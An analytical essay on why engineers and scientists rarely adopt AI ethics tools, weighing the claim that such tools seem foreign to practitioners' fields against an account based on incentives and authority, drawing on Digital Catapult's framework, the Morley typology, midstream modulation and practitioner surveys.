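# Why scientists and engineers rarely adopt ethics tools that seem foreign to their field

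## The claim that ethics tools fail because they seem foreign to the work

Governments, companies, universities and professional bodies have published many principles, codes of conduct, checklists, toolkits, workshop plans and documentation templates for building technology ethically, especially artificial intelligence (AI). A normative tool is any such instrument meant to guide what people ought to do in their work. Its intended users are practitioners, who include engineers, data scientists, laboratory researchers, designers, product managers and anyone else who builds or studies the technology. In *Ethics as a service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) reported more than 160 AI ethics documents, but saw little evidence that the practical tools derived from them had made AI systems easier to govern. There are several competing explanations. One is that practitioners don't adopt the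 tools because they see them as somebody else's business. The main rival explanation is incentives and power.

A British case illustrates the first explanation. In September 2018 Digital Catapult, an innovation centre for digital technology, released an ethics framework for start-ups in its Machine Intelligence Garage, a programme that gives young machine-learning companies computing power and business support. An ethics committee led by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote it. Digital Catapult's *Ethics Framework* (2021) consists of seven concepts, each with its own questions. Every start-up in the programme discussed the framework with two of the committee's advisers. More than 35 had done so by April 2020, when Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020) described how the conversations had gone.

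One of the seven headings was "use data responsibly". The questions under it included whether a company's uses of data were proportionate to the problem, and whether people could remove themselves from the dataset and from any model trained on it. Companies commonly replied either that they collected no personal data, and so did not need to engage with this part of the framework, or that they complied with the GDPR, the European data protection law. The advisers had to keep returning to these questions because the founders treated them as a matter of legal compliance, as they already did other questions about data.

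The start-ups did not reject the whole exercise. They spoke confidently about the benefits of their products, and some had dropped projects they thought would be unfair to somebody. The advisers encountered this deflection even though the tool's makers had tried to avoid sounding foreign. Digital Catapult's launch announcement (2018) quoted Floridi calling for a practical framework in the language of the people who develop AI products.

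### The 2025 argument and its three moments

Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) write in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* that ethics principles and tools have yet to enter the everyday practice of research and development. This is partly because they are "presented as external entities with respect to particular domains of science and technology", and so lack relatability. An external tool is one that practitioners see as foreign to their field, and relatability is the degree to which they recognise a tool as being about their own work, in terms they use.

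Hladikova and colleagues call external presentation only one factor among others. The word "presented" also leaves open whether the tools merely look foreign, in which case a better presentation might be enough, or are foreign, in which case somebody has to rebuild them.

Hladikova and colleagues set the claim in a short history of AI ethics with three "moments". In the first, the moment of principles, organisations of every kind wrote down what ethical AI should be. Their documents more or less converged on five principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (leave people the power to decide), justice, and explicability (make the system understandable and someone accountable for it). The first four come from medical ethics. In the second, the moment of practical tools, researchers tried to turn the principles into things a developer could do. The third moment,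 which Hladikova and colleagues want to bring about, would consist of tools that practitioners find relatable and that fit a particular domain, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

The central work in the push for practical tools is *From What to How*, a typology that Morley, Floridi and colleagues at Oxford and Digital Catapult posted in 2019 and published in a journal in 2020. It is a grid with the five principles down the side and seven stages of development along the top: business case, design, procurement of training and test data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. The team checked over 1,000 search results from the literature, reviewed 425 sources and placed the methods they found in the grid. A developer worried about non-maleficence could read along that row and find privacy principles for the planning stage, software that strips a dataset down to what the program needs,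 a tutorial on training classifiers to resist hostile inputs, and a procedure for auditing privacy after launch. Hladikova and colleagues count 106 tools and methods in the typology.

Developers had the most tools to choose from for explicability at the testing stage, mostly statistical techniques for explaining a model's output after the fact, while the deployment column was nearly empty. Morley and colleagues suspected that explanation had attracted so much effort because it looks like a problem mathematics can solve. On that reading, tools were most plentiful where an ethical demand most resembled ordinary engineering. They also doubted that these techniques gave the people affected any meaningful explanation, which suggests that a tool can suit engineers well and still miss its purpose.

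Their main complaint about the collection was a lack of usability, meaning how easily the intended users can operate a tool. Most of the methods came with little help on how to apply them. Even where the code was open, the documentation was often thin and the skill required high. Low usability is different from low relatability. A fairness library may address exactly the problem a data scientist is working on but be hard to install, while a two-minute questionnaire about beneficence is easy to fill in but may seem irrelevant to everyone asked to complete it. The typology is evidence of poor usability, but it provides very little evidence about relatability.

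The survey by Morley and colleagues also gives weak support to the idea that domain-specific tools had yet to arrive. They included only tools that applied across industries, so their survey cannot show that individual sectors had none of their own. They acknowledged that this restriction had certainly made them miss a large number of tools, in addition to any that companies had built for internal use. The third moment is best read as a proposal about where effort should go. It is shaky as a description of historical stages, because Floridi was already asking for a framework in developers' own language in 2018, before the typology existed.

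### Where the wording comes from

The meaning of "relatable" shifts between two 2021 articles by much the same team. In *Ethics as a service*, Morley and colleagues predicted that moving attention from principles to repeatable procedure would make AI ethics "seem more relatable to AI practitioners", because it would bring out the likeness to quality assurance and safety testing. For the claim about external presentation, however, Hladikova and colleagues cite the later article, *Operationalising AI ethics*. In it, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) drew on a small survey and six interviews, and urged ethicists to work with journalists and public engagement specialists to make the subject relatable to both practitioners and the public. They proposed moving from abstract principles to questions such as whether a product is the right solution for the problem.

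One interviewee in that study described ethics as "something else to do" on top of the work. In response, Morley and colleagues proposed putting ethical prompts inside the project-management software that teams already use, and making "ethics review" as ordinary as code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes. This comes close to the 2025 claim, but the obstacles here are abstraction and extra burden, and neither is quite the same as foreignness to a field. When Morley and colleagues use the word "external" in their findings, they are describing audits and other outside checks on companies, which they want more of.

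The shift is clearest in the two papers' lists of requirements. Hladikova and colleagues say they align with the earlier article and cite it for a list of five requirements, but that article lists six.

| What guidance for practitioners should do | Morley and colleagues, 2021 | Hladikova and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Go beyond general professional guidelines | Yes | Yes |
| Require no deep background in philosophy | Yes | Yes |
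| Reflect the normative status of ethical reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Apply in practice to real ethical decisions | Yes | No |
| Help developers think through future scenarios | Yes | No |
| Involve stakeholders in design decisions, beyond consulting them | Yes | Yes |
| Reflect the language and tensions of particular fields | No | Yes |

The third moment depends entirely on the demand that a tool reflect a field's own language and tensions. The 2025 paper credits this demand to Morley and colleagues, but it therefore appears to be the paper's own addition. This doesn't count against the demand, but it means the citation provides no evidence for it. Even the original six requirements are premises of Morley and colleagues' study, not findings, because they come from the article's introduction, before the survey and interviews.

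Hladikova and colleagues' second source for their premise is the doctoral thesis that their co-author Andreia Martinho completed at Delft University of Technology under a fuller surname. *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Martins Martinho Bessa, 2022) starts from the premise that empirical information helps AI ethics give practical guidance, but it also argues that ethical work needs context, because AI serves many fields, and that this work often reaches developers as a top-down set of guidelines, checklists or standards. Its example is the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which turns principles into requirements effectively enough, in Martinho's view, but also encourages box-ticking.

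The most telling evidence in the thesis comes from self-driving cars, where Martinho compared the scholarly literature with companies' reports. Scholars wrote mostly about versions of the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a vehicle must hit one person or another. The companies' reports contained no such dilemmas. They alluded indirectly to extreme traffic situations, but focused on safety, cybersecurity and avoiding collisions. Martinho concluded that the trolley problem's unrealistic premises had put other communities off the debate. In this field, at least, the tensions within the work differ visibly from the ones ethicists chose for it. But the comparison covers only documents, so it doesn't show whether engineers would use a tool that better matched their concerns.

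Neither cited work compares the uptake of tools that practitioners find foreign with the uptake of tools they find familiar. The sources are also less independent than the number of citations might suggest. Floridi co-wrote all three Morley papers and chaired Digital Catapult's ethics committee, and several of the other co-authors worked at Digital Catapult, so their agreement is the settled view of one experienced group. The causal claim is a plausible hypothesis that needs evidence from other sources.

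### Four ways a tool can be external

Hladikova and colleagues do not say exactly what makes a tool external, and the word can mean at least four things. I have no theory behind sorting these meanings, but it helps the reader because we can often learn little about tools that are external in one sense from evidence about tools that are external in another.

A tool can seem foreign because of its vocabulary. The typology lists the tutorial on hostile inputs under "non-maleficence", but an engineer could work on that problem for a year without encountering the term.

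An ethics tool can seem foreign because of who wrote it. A philosopher chaired Digital Catapult's committee and a High Court judge sat on its steering board, though its advisory group included a former Google software engineer. Rewriting the text does not address this problem. One remedy is embedding, in which an ethicist or social scientist works inside a laboratory or team alongside its members.

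An ethics tool can seem foreign because it falls outside the sequence of tasks that a team regards as its work, even if the wording is clear and someone at the next desk wrote it. Morley and colleagues describe practitioners who treat a tool as a one-off test, complete it to earn some sort of mark of approval, and then forget it.

The hardest case is a tool whose aims are foreign to the work. One question in Digital Catapult's framework was what would happen to a start-up's data and software if another company bought it. Any founder can understand that question but may still think it has nothing to do with building the product. Better wording will not help much, because the question is meant to introduce a concern that the project lacked. A designer can make the aims familiar by dropping the awkward ones, but this risks co-optation, in which ethics work comes to serve an organisation's existing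 goals and loses its power to question them.

The start-ups' most common answer was that they complied with the GDPR, even though legislators wrote it in legal language and for purposes that few companies would have chosen. This is hardly a fair test, because the GDPR, unlike a voluntary framework, carries penalties. But it does show that foreignness alone does not stop practitioners from making something part of the job.

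### The chain of links

As an account of cause and effect, the claim has three links, and researchers can test each by itself.

The first step in the claim, that presenting a tool as external makes it less relatable, could be tested by giving similar groups of practitioners the same content, varying one feature between groups (the vocabulary, the named author or the point in the project when it arrives), and asking whether the tool concerns their work. If the answers barely differ, the problem is the content or the aims. The Digital Catapult consultations hint at this, since plain wording did not prevent the deflection, but they had no comparison group.

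The next step in the argument is that low relatability causes non-adoption. Adoption means using a tool repeatedly in real work, not just approving of it or trying it once. Approval is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but measuring adoption requires records or observation. Other causes also complicate the claim, because people abandon tools that are badly documented, that take too long or that no manager has asked for, however relatable they are. Adoption might even cause relatability, since teams could come to regard a practice as their own after doing it every week for years. In that case, low relatability would be a result of non-adoption and could hardly explain it.

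The last step in the argument is that practice stays the same when engineers don't adopt a tool. This doesn't always hold, because a new law, a customer's demand or a public scandal may change what engineers do even if they never use the toolkit. For anyone designing a tool, it matters more that adoption may not change practice either. A tool is effective to the extent that using it causes the change in decisions or products it was made to bring about, and a widely adopted tool may not be effective at all. Morley and colleagues warn that such tools could even do harm by giving their users a false sense of security.

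The remedy that Hladikova and colleagues propose might not work even if their diagnosis is right. Suppose that people adopt a tool only if it is relatable and usable, and they have the time and a manager's consent to use it. Low relatability would then cause tools to fail, but a team that made its tool more relatable might see no extra use because the other three conditions were still unmet. For the same reason, a trial in which a more relatable tool goes unused counts against the diagnosis only if the intended users had the time, skill and permission to use it.

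## Theories of why outside ethics is ignored, and the rival account from incentives

The idea that researchers ignore ethics because it comes from outside their work is older than AI ethics. Much of the theory comes from scholars who worked with nanotechnologists and synthetic biologists in the 2000s and 2010s. They asked why research on the social effects of science so rarely affected what scientists did. Their answers apply fairly well to developers who are given an ethics checklist.

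### Ethics at the point where engineers make decisions

Governments usually try to steer a technology either before research begins, by choosing what to fund, or after a product exists, by regulating it. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham (2006), in *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, call these stages upstream and downstream. They argue that both are often the wrong time to act, because nobody can accurately predict upstream what the research will lead to, and by the downstream stage the technology has too much momentum to redirect easily. The midstream is the research and development between these stages, where scientists and engineers decide how to do the work that funders have approved. A funder may pay for a lighter material, for instance, but the laboratory chooses the ingredients and the tests, and decides when to give up on a design.

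"Modulation" means adjusting work that is already under way. Researchers do this all the time, for example after a group meeting or a peer review, without thinking of it as governance. Once they notice what influences their decisions, they can adjust their work deliberately, and eventually with a social goal in mind. An ethicist who wants to help would therefore start with decisions the researchers already face.

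Lists of ethical principles come from outside engineering, and engineers routinely exclude broader considerations to keep a problem manageable. Engineering schools largely teach them to do this. Fisher and colleagues argue that choosing the right principles matters less than reaching the point where principles "make sense to midstream agents in the first place".

This is an argument, though later writers have treated it as a finding. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, write that the 2006 article "found" societal considerations most likely to influence research at the midstream. But the article does not compare midstream efforts with any others, and it only briefly mentions the laboratory case studies two of its authors had already done. Fisher and colleagues expected many opportunities to make researchers more aware of their choices,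 but relatively few to change the direction of a technology.

### The complaint about ethics as outside commentary

In the early 1990s, the United States set up a programme to study the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA. In theory, ELSI researchers worked out the likely consequences of the science and reported them to policymakers upstream and regulators downstream. The scientists doing the research were not the main audience.

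Balmer, Calvert and colleagues (2016), in *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*, describe this arrangement from the social scientists' side. The ten of them had worked with synthetic biologists, who engineer living things, for a combined total of more than 48 years. They complain that ELSI projects dwell on the promises made for a technology, neglect what scientists do every day, and can turn into box-ticking. Funders and governments ask social scientists to anticipate negative consequences, so scientists come to see them as the people who say no. Some social scientists are invited at the last minute, when a grant application needs a social component. Scientists who encounter ethics this way have little reason to think of it as part of their science.

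Balmer and colleagues' five rules are to develop ways of collaborating with the scientists, take risks, reflect jointly on how the collaboration is going, openly discuss the goals the two sides do not share, and behave as good neighbours who stay close despite their differences. None of the rules involves making ethics more agreeable. Balmer and colleagues reject any requirement to "get on board" with a project's aims, and they want scientists to change how they work too.

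Balmer and colleagues also say that scientists complain that social science is opaque and overly technical, but are content for their own literature to remain inaccessible to outsiders. They attribute this imbalance to power, and they expect universities, funders and governments to obstruct good relations even where the individuals get on well. Their evidence is their own experience, without a comparison group. Still, it shows that even critics who want ethics to move inside the laboratory accept part of the rival explanation.

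### Compatibility with what people already do

The American sociologist Everett Rogers developed a much more general theory of how new ideas and technologies spread. Under this theory, people adopt an innovation faster if it does well on five attributes. *Questions addressed by evidence (Rogers)* (1998), a page from a university computer science department, lists them as questions. Is the technology better than what is already available (relative advantage)? Is it consistent with the values, past experience and needs of the people who might adopt it (compatibility)? How easy is it to understand and use (complexity)? Can people try it on a limited basis (trialability)? Can others see the results (observability)?

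Compatibility is the attribute closest to relatability. TheoryHub, Newcastle University's online reference on academic theories, defines it by how prospective adopters view the innovation, so it also depends on perception. But compatibility is broader because it includes needs. A privacy checklist may be clearly relevant to an engineer's work and still conflict with the need to ship the product on Friday. A finding that compatible ethics tools spread faster would support the explanation from foreignness only if the incompatible tools clashed with people's values or experience. If they clashed with deadlines, the finding would support the explanation from incentives.

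Ethics tools are also weak on two of the other attributes, relative advantage and observability. Their benefits often go to someone other than the user, and their best result is a harm that never happens, which nobody can observe. Even the most relatable tool has these problems. Compatibility is an awkward goal for ethics, because a perfectly compatible tool would require no change in what people do.

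### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Doctors treat ethics as part of their job, and AI ethicists borrowed most of their principles from medicine. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles or similar statements for AI. He gave four reasons to doubt that the principles would work as well in AI as in medicine.

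Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders, so public and private interests compete whenever an ethical question arises.

Medicine also has centuries of argument about what makes a good doctor. AI developers come from many disciplines with different histories, and the codes of their two big professional associations, the IEEE and the ACM, are short and theoretical. The effects of a doctor's decision are often immediate and visible, whereas a developer may never learn how a design choice affected people.

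Hospitals also have ways to turn principles into decisions, including ethics committees, licensing schemes and a large stock of precedents. Mittelstadt notes that clinicians rarely invoke high-level principles explicitly when making decisions, because they rely mostly on institutional policies and earlier cases. Efforts to get developers to talk about beneficence should take into account that even doctors rarely use the word.

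The remaining difference is accountability. Law and professional bodies can punish a doctor who breaks the rules, and AI development has nothing as strong.

Mittelstadt's comparison of AI development with medicine supports both explanations. AI development lacks a shared history and proven methods, which helps explain why ethics seems foreign, because developers have no common tradition for it to belong to. It also lacks a fiduciary duty and accountability, which are matters of incentives and authority. Medicine differs from AI development in all four respects, so the comparison can't show which matters most.

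Medical ethics also came partly from outside medicine. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was about professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Atrocities in Nazi Germany led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee Syphilis Study, led to the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report. Courts and legislators brought about much of this change, and the four principles became established in medical training only afterwards. It seems that practitioners can come to treat ethics imposed by outsiders as their own, though this may take decades and legal pressure.

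### Four ways of bringing ethics into technical work

"Inside" and "outside" are too crude for anyone designing a tool, because they run values and capacities together. *Mapping the Integrative Field* (Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2015) separates the two. An approach may serve practitioners' existing goals or introduce new ones (values), and it may develop their existing skills and knowledge or supply new expertise (capacities). The paper calls whatever practitioners already have "native" and whatever comes from elsewhere "alternative". Combining the two distinctions gives four modes.

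| Mode | Values | Capacities | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitate | Native | Native | Toolbox Project | The project co-opts it |
| Augment | Native | Alternative | Value Sensitive Design | Engineers leave ethics to the specialists |
| Problematize | Alternative | Native | Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) | Practitioners resist it |
| Reform | Alternative | Alternative | Human Practices | Practitioners throw it out |

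The Toolbox Project runs workshops for interdisciplinary research teams. Participants respond to statements about what good research involves and discover where their assumptions differ. The workshops are meant to help the team communicate better and reach the goals it already has.

Value Sensitive Design gives designers a method that is new to them. They identify the values and people at stake, study how closely people's behaviour matches the values they profess, and examine which values the technical system favours. Fisher and colleagues place the method near native values because designers often use it to support a project's existing goals.

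In STIR, a humanist or social scientist joins a laboratory and regularly talks with researchers about their decisions. The visitor's ideal is for researchers to be more deliberate, but the visitor relies on them to adjust their own practice. Human Practices brought anthropologists and ethicists into synthetic biology. They came with their own concepts and an aim, "mutual flourishing", that biologists had not asked for.

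Fisher and colleagues offer these placements as illustrations and admit that real projects move between modes. STIR, for instance, uses researchers' existing values as a route to broader ones. They give no measurements of uptake, but they expect reform to be the hardest mode and facilitation the easiest. Practitioners in a reform project have more to learn, and perhaps to unlearn, and they can't connect the extra effort to anything they already care about.

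Hladikova and colleagues propose tools in the language of each field. Changing the language mostly affects capacities, so it could move a tool from reform to problematizing. It could not move the tool to facilitation, because the questions about unfamiliar aims would remain.

Fisher and colleagues suggest that each approach borrow from the one diagonally opposite. For example, consultants who supply ethical expertise could also train engineers to raise ethical questions themselves, so that the engineers don't come to see ethics as the consultants' job.

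### The account from incentives and authority

Practitioners may ignore ethics tools simply because nobody rewards them for using one and they lack the authority to act on the results. If so, a tool's vocabulary and authorship hardly affect whether they adopt it.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls ethical principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can define "justice" or "beneficence" to suit a product it has already decided to build. They are isolated because the industry and the degree courses that feed it pay ethics little attention, which is close to the complaint about foreignness. Only the charge of toothlessness belongs fully to the rival account. Munn cites the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, who reviewed 22 sets of guidelines, found no means of enforcement, and concluded that economic incentives easily override the values.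 In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects against its principles, but the council would have had no power to veto anything. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, writes that there is "no legal demand to be ethical".

Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, focuses more on who gets to decide. Individual engineers typically have little power over corporate strategy. Executives can keep them from learning the full scope of a project, and engineers who protest often resign or are replaced. Interviews in Silicon Valley also suggest that the people responsible for ethics feel pressure to tie it to revenue. On this account, engineers who say that questions about social harm are not part of their job may be describing the job accurately.

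Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell is the hardest case for the foreignness account, because being insiders did not protect them once their ethics work threatened the business. They were AI researchers who led the company's Ethical AI team, and the dispute began with a research paper on the limitations and harms of large language models, a technology central to Google's business. Google tried to make them retract the paper, and both had left the company within months. Green describes both departures as firings, though Google called Gebru's a resignation. The case was extreme, and it concerned published research rather than a tool for daily use.

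Incentives may even explain which tools exist. Green draws on research showing that companies absorb the demands of social movements most easily when part of the movement will work with them and when they can turn a demand into a technical fix. A fairness toolkit is one such fix. Morley and colleagues thought that tools for explaining a model's output were so common because the problem looks mathematical, but they may also be common because a company can adopt one without changing how it makes money.

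### Asilomar and the uses of inside ethics

Green argues that ethics that practitioners run for themselves can also keep other people out. Green's example is a 1975 meeting at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. Biologists had recently learned to splice DNA from different organisms and had temporarily stopped some of the experiments. Calls for more public participation in decisions about genetic engineering alarmed them, and they wanted to show that they could govern it themselves. The organisers kept the most controversial applications, biological warfare and human genetic engineering, off the agenda. The participants treated what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could credibly discuss.

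Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham had used the same episode to make nearly the opposite point. They saw the temporary ban as an unusually strong case of scientists controlling their work from within, because for once control outweighed promotion. Both descriptions can be true, since the biologists did stop some experiments and, at Asilomar, largely kept the decision about how to restart them to themselves. The biologists' motives are less certain than the agenda, because Green relies on a single earlier publication for the claim that self-interest was more evident there than altruism.

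If anything, Asilomar supports the foreignness account, since biologists accepted restrictions that biologists had written. The problem is what they left out, and Green sees a parallel in the European Commission's expert group on AI, which produced the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI that Martinho criticised for encouraging box-ticking. Only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had the task of drafting "red lines" that AI should never cross, and industry representatives had them removed. A group can get its rules adopted by leaving out whatever its members would have rejected.

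### Replies from defenders of principles and of internal work

Defenders of written principles can concede that a document cannot enforce itself and still argue that it is useful, because laws, contracts and certification schemes can enforce it. Manufacturers already certify many of their own products for the European CE mark, under rules backed by law. Principles can also inform technical standards, which regulators may later adopt.

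Vague wording in ethics guidelines can also be useful. If a condition is more common in one group than in another and a model predicts it imperfectly, the model generally can't have the same error rates for both groups and also produce risk scores that mean the same thing in each. Both are reasonable definitions of fairness. No one definition suits every product, but a guideline can require a team to choose one and publish its reasons. This leaves the company much discretion, so the case for vague wording is strongest when someone outside the company can check the choice.

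Munn recommends more attention to auditing, among other things, but somebody has to write the criteria auditors need. The White House said in December 2026 that several large AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors.

In *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), the journal issue that opens with Green's article, Salomé Viljoen argues that law is as politically contested as ethics and helped to structure the industry's ethical crises. In the same issue, Elettra Bietti looks for a middle ground between "ethics-washing", in which companies use talk of ethics to deflect criticism and regulation, and "ethics-bashing", the dismissal of ethics altogether. Green also thinks moral philosophy is essential, but objects to what companies do in its name.

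Those who favour working from the inside reply that rules have only limited influence on technical work. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham point out that standards are largely static, go out of date and often don't fit changing research. An outside authority can make a team fill in a form but can't make anyone think about it, and Green's own description of research ethics, with its forms and checkboxes, somewhat supports this view. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham still expected midstream work to succeed best alongside public engagement and other outside feedback.

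Incentives also don't easily explain why engineers at one company take some ethics workshops seriously and dismiss others. Lange and colleagues attribute this difference to epistemic trust, meaning how credible and relevant an intervention seems to the people in it. But this line of reply assumes that engineers have some real choice. If management has already fixed the design, the business model and the release date, engineers will have little left to decide, even after a very credible workshop.

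### Where the two accounts make different predictions

Both accounts can explain why engineers leave a checklist unused or call ethics somebody else's job. The Digital Catapult start-ups are only slightly more informative. Their founders run their own companies, so a lack of authority can't explain why they deflected questions about data. A lack of time or money could, and they may have cited data protection law in reply because breaking it carries penalties. To separate the accounts, researchers need cases in which engineers have little incentive to use a familiar tool or a strong incentive to use an unfamiliar one.

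| Observation | If foreignness is the main cause | If incentives are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A company rewrites a tool in its engineers' own terms and changes nothing else | Repeated use rises | Use barely changes |
| A company keeps an unfamiliar tool as it is, but gives teams time for it and makes product release depend on it | Teams fill in the forms and decide as before | Teams use it seriously and some decisions change |
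| A familiar tool leads to a recommendation that would cost the company revenue | Teams treat it like other technical advice | Managers overrule it or drop the tool |
| Teams with the same targets and deadlines differ in how much they use a tool | Use depends on how well the tool fits each team's field | Use depends on whether each team's manager asks for it |
| A company stops requiring a tool after several years | Teams that have come to see it as theirs carry on | Use falls away |

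To distinguish between the two accounts, researchers would have to look at practitioners' decisions rather than completed forms, because both accounts allow for plenty of completed forms when a tool is compulsory. Practitioners' own explanations are also weak evidence because they can fit both accounts. People may say "This isn't relevant to my work" about anything their manager never mentions, and "I don't have time" may be a polite way of calling a tool irrelevant.

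The first two observations in the table would be most useful if made in a single trial with four groups of teams. One group would get the original tool, the second a version written in the terms of the teams' own field, the third the original tool with time and authority to use it, and the fourth both changes. If use rose only in the fourth group, familiarity and incentives would both be necessary, and there would be little point in arguing over which is the main cause.

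Researchers could also ask practitioners to rewrite an ethics tool for themselves and then compare the two versions. If practitioners rejected the original only because it seemed foreign, they should change the vocabulary and examples but keep most of the difficult questions. If Green is right about Asilomar, they will drop the questions that could stop a project or give outsiders a say in it.

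## What practitioners say in surveys

Most of the evidence on why practitioners use or ignore ethics tools comes from asking them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two reported controlled experiments. Surveys usually reach more people than interviews do, but they measure approval of a tool much better than its adoption.

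### What 54 practitioners asked for

For *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley and colleagues shared a survey link on social media and mailing lists and received 54 responses. They also interviewed six people from start-ups, big technology companies and the public sector for between 20 minutes and an hour each. They found the start-up interviewees through Digital Catapult's programme, so those interviewees had probably already discussed its ethics framework.

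Of the survey respondents, 91% said that designing AI products ethically was very important, but far fewer had tools for doing so. Only 13% had used ethical design specifications, while 28% said they would find them useful. The gap was smaller for codes of conduct, which about 20% had used and 24% said they would find useful. Just 6% had used an external ethics audit. The sample had only 54 people, so about seven had used design specifications, fifteen would have liked to, and three had used an audit.

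Nearly all respondents called ethical design very important, but about seven in ten did not pick design specifications as something that would help them achieve it. Demand was therefore low, as was use, though Morley and colleagues took the gap between the two as a sign that ethicists were not yet supplying what practitioners need.

When asked which principles their company claimed to follow, respondents most often named privacy and security (41%) and least often named autonomy and solidarity (7%). These answers may reflect company policy more than what practitioners know or care about. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Privacy also came first in all of them, but results for fairness and transparency varied.

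From this pattern Morley and colleagues infer that practitioners act on ethical principles mainly because of the law, since data protection is the one area where a company must pay the cost. The inference is reasonable and fits the start-up founders who cited the GDPR when asked about data, but the survey respondents didn't say this themselves. Asked about the benefits of ethical design, they most often named better social impact (46%) and more trust from consumers (43%).

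The interviews are more useful for comparing the two explanations. One interviewee said the existing frameworks made AI ethics feel "tick-boxy" and "buzzwordy". Several said they would prefer enforceable standards, provided the standards made ethics relatable and actionable. This preference partly supports both explanations. An enforceable standard gives engineers a reason for the extra work that their managers have to accept, and according to the incentives account, engineers lack such a reason. But the interviewees also wanted the standards to be relatable, which suggests that enforcement alone would not be enough, because engineers might comply with a rule they couldn't connect to their work and learn nothing from it.

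Other answers point more to incentives. Fewer than two-thirds of the survey respondents were confident that they knew whom to approach with an ethical concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had time to think about such concerns. Several interviewees suggested requiring AI companies to insure themselves against ethical harms, which might push them to use impact assessments. One interviewee described a lack of knowledge, which neither friendlier vocabulary nor stricter management would fix. This person said that people want to do the right thing but "just don't know what that is or how to do it".

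### A relatable tool and nine replies

Hladikova and colleagues then built the kind of tool they had called for. They started from the Morley typology, removed methods that were no longer available and added newer ones, such as the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They published it on GitBook, a platform that software teams use for technical documentation. Seven of its eight sections follow the stages of development, much as the typology does, and the eighth is called "Fostering Ethics and Virtues". Users can search it by asking questions in ordinary language, and companies can make their own versions under an open-source licence. A separate tab covers autonomous driving.

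This design mostly addresses one way a tool can seem foreign, its place in the workflow. An engineer can open the testing section while testing. The vocabulary is only partly translated, at least in the inventory behind the tool, which still sorts methods by ethical principle and by moral theory. For example, it lists the need for documentation and metadata under "deontology", the family of theories that base morality on duties. The choice of industry is also odd. Hladikova and colleagues picked autonomous driving partly because ethicists often use it to illustrate trade-offs in traffic, a subject Martinho had found missing from the companies' own reports.

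A survey emailed to 40 autonomous-driving companies in January 2024 received nine responses, from five software developers, three people in research and development and one product manager. All nine called the tool relatable. Seven approved of its flow and two did not. On adoption, three said yes and three said no, and the other three are missing from the published table.

All nine practitioners in the pilot found the tool relatable, but a sample that small leaves a good deal of doubt. If only 66% of all practitioners in the industry would find it relatable, the chance that nine picked at random would all say so is 0.66^9, or about 2.4%. That is about where a conventional 95% confidence interval stops, so the result is compatible with any true share from about 66% upwards. For adoption, three out of six is compatible with anything from 12% to 88%, so the pilot gives almost no information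 about how many practitioners would adopt the tool.

Those ranges would apply to a random sample, but this sample was not random. Someone who thinks an ethics tool does not concern them will probably delete an email about it, so the people most likely to call the tool unrelatable were also the least likely to reply. Hladikova and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is a clear limitation, though they also write in their abstract that the study "validated this approach".

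The pilot was small, but it shows that relatability is not sufficient for adoption, because at least three people found the tool relatable and still said they would not adopt it. The pilot can't show whether relatability is necessary, or even helpful, because everyone found the tool relatable and there was no comparison group who found it foreign.

In written comments, participants often said that the language was still too high-level. They wanted case studies, step-by-step instructions, recommendations for coding practice and a way to tell critical steps from merely desirable ones when resources were short. Hladikova and colleagues conclude that this shows the need for relatable tools "once again", but these participants had just said that the tool was relatable. Most of their requests are about usability, and the request for priorities is also about time. On a questionnaire, "relatable"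 may mean only that the subject seems relevant, which would be a fairly easy standard to meet.

### What software companies reported earlier

An older interview study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found the same mixture of approval and distance. Every respondent agreed that ethics was useful to their organisation, but one said that AI "really isn't at the level" where it would need in-depth ethical consideration, and only the respondent developing a medical system took a more practical view. Yet all of them were concerned in some way with transparency, predictability, accountability and responsibility. They were already working on what ethicists would call ethics, but they regarded ethics as too theoretical to help. This is good evidence for the first link in the foreignness account, because respondents were put off more by the label than by the problems.

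Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020), in *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, surveyed 249 people in 211 software companies, of which 111 were Finnish and 53 American. About half of the companies developed AI, and their answers hardly differed from those of the other companies. One would expect a larger difference if AI ethics guidelines were affecting practice, so Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that the guidelines had had no notable effect. But without an earlier survey for comparison, nobody can tell whether both kinds of company had improved.

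Many of these respondents had some authority, so powerlessness is a poor explanation for all of their answers. Asked how far they could personally affect their organisation's software, 68% chose a value from 4 to 7 on a scale that ended in full authority. When asked about liability for harm, 39% skipped the question or said they didn't know. Of those who answered a question about responsibility, 36% thought it was enough to meet the mandatory regulatory standards, and that users were then responsible for their own safety.

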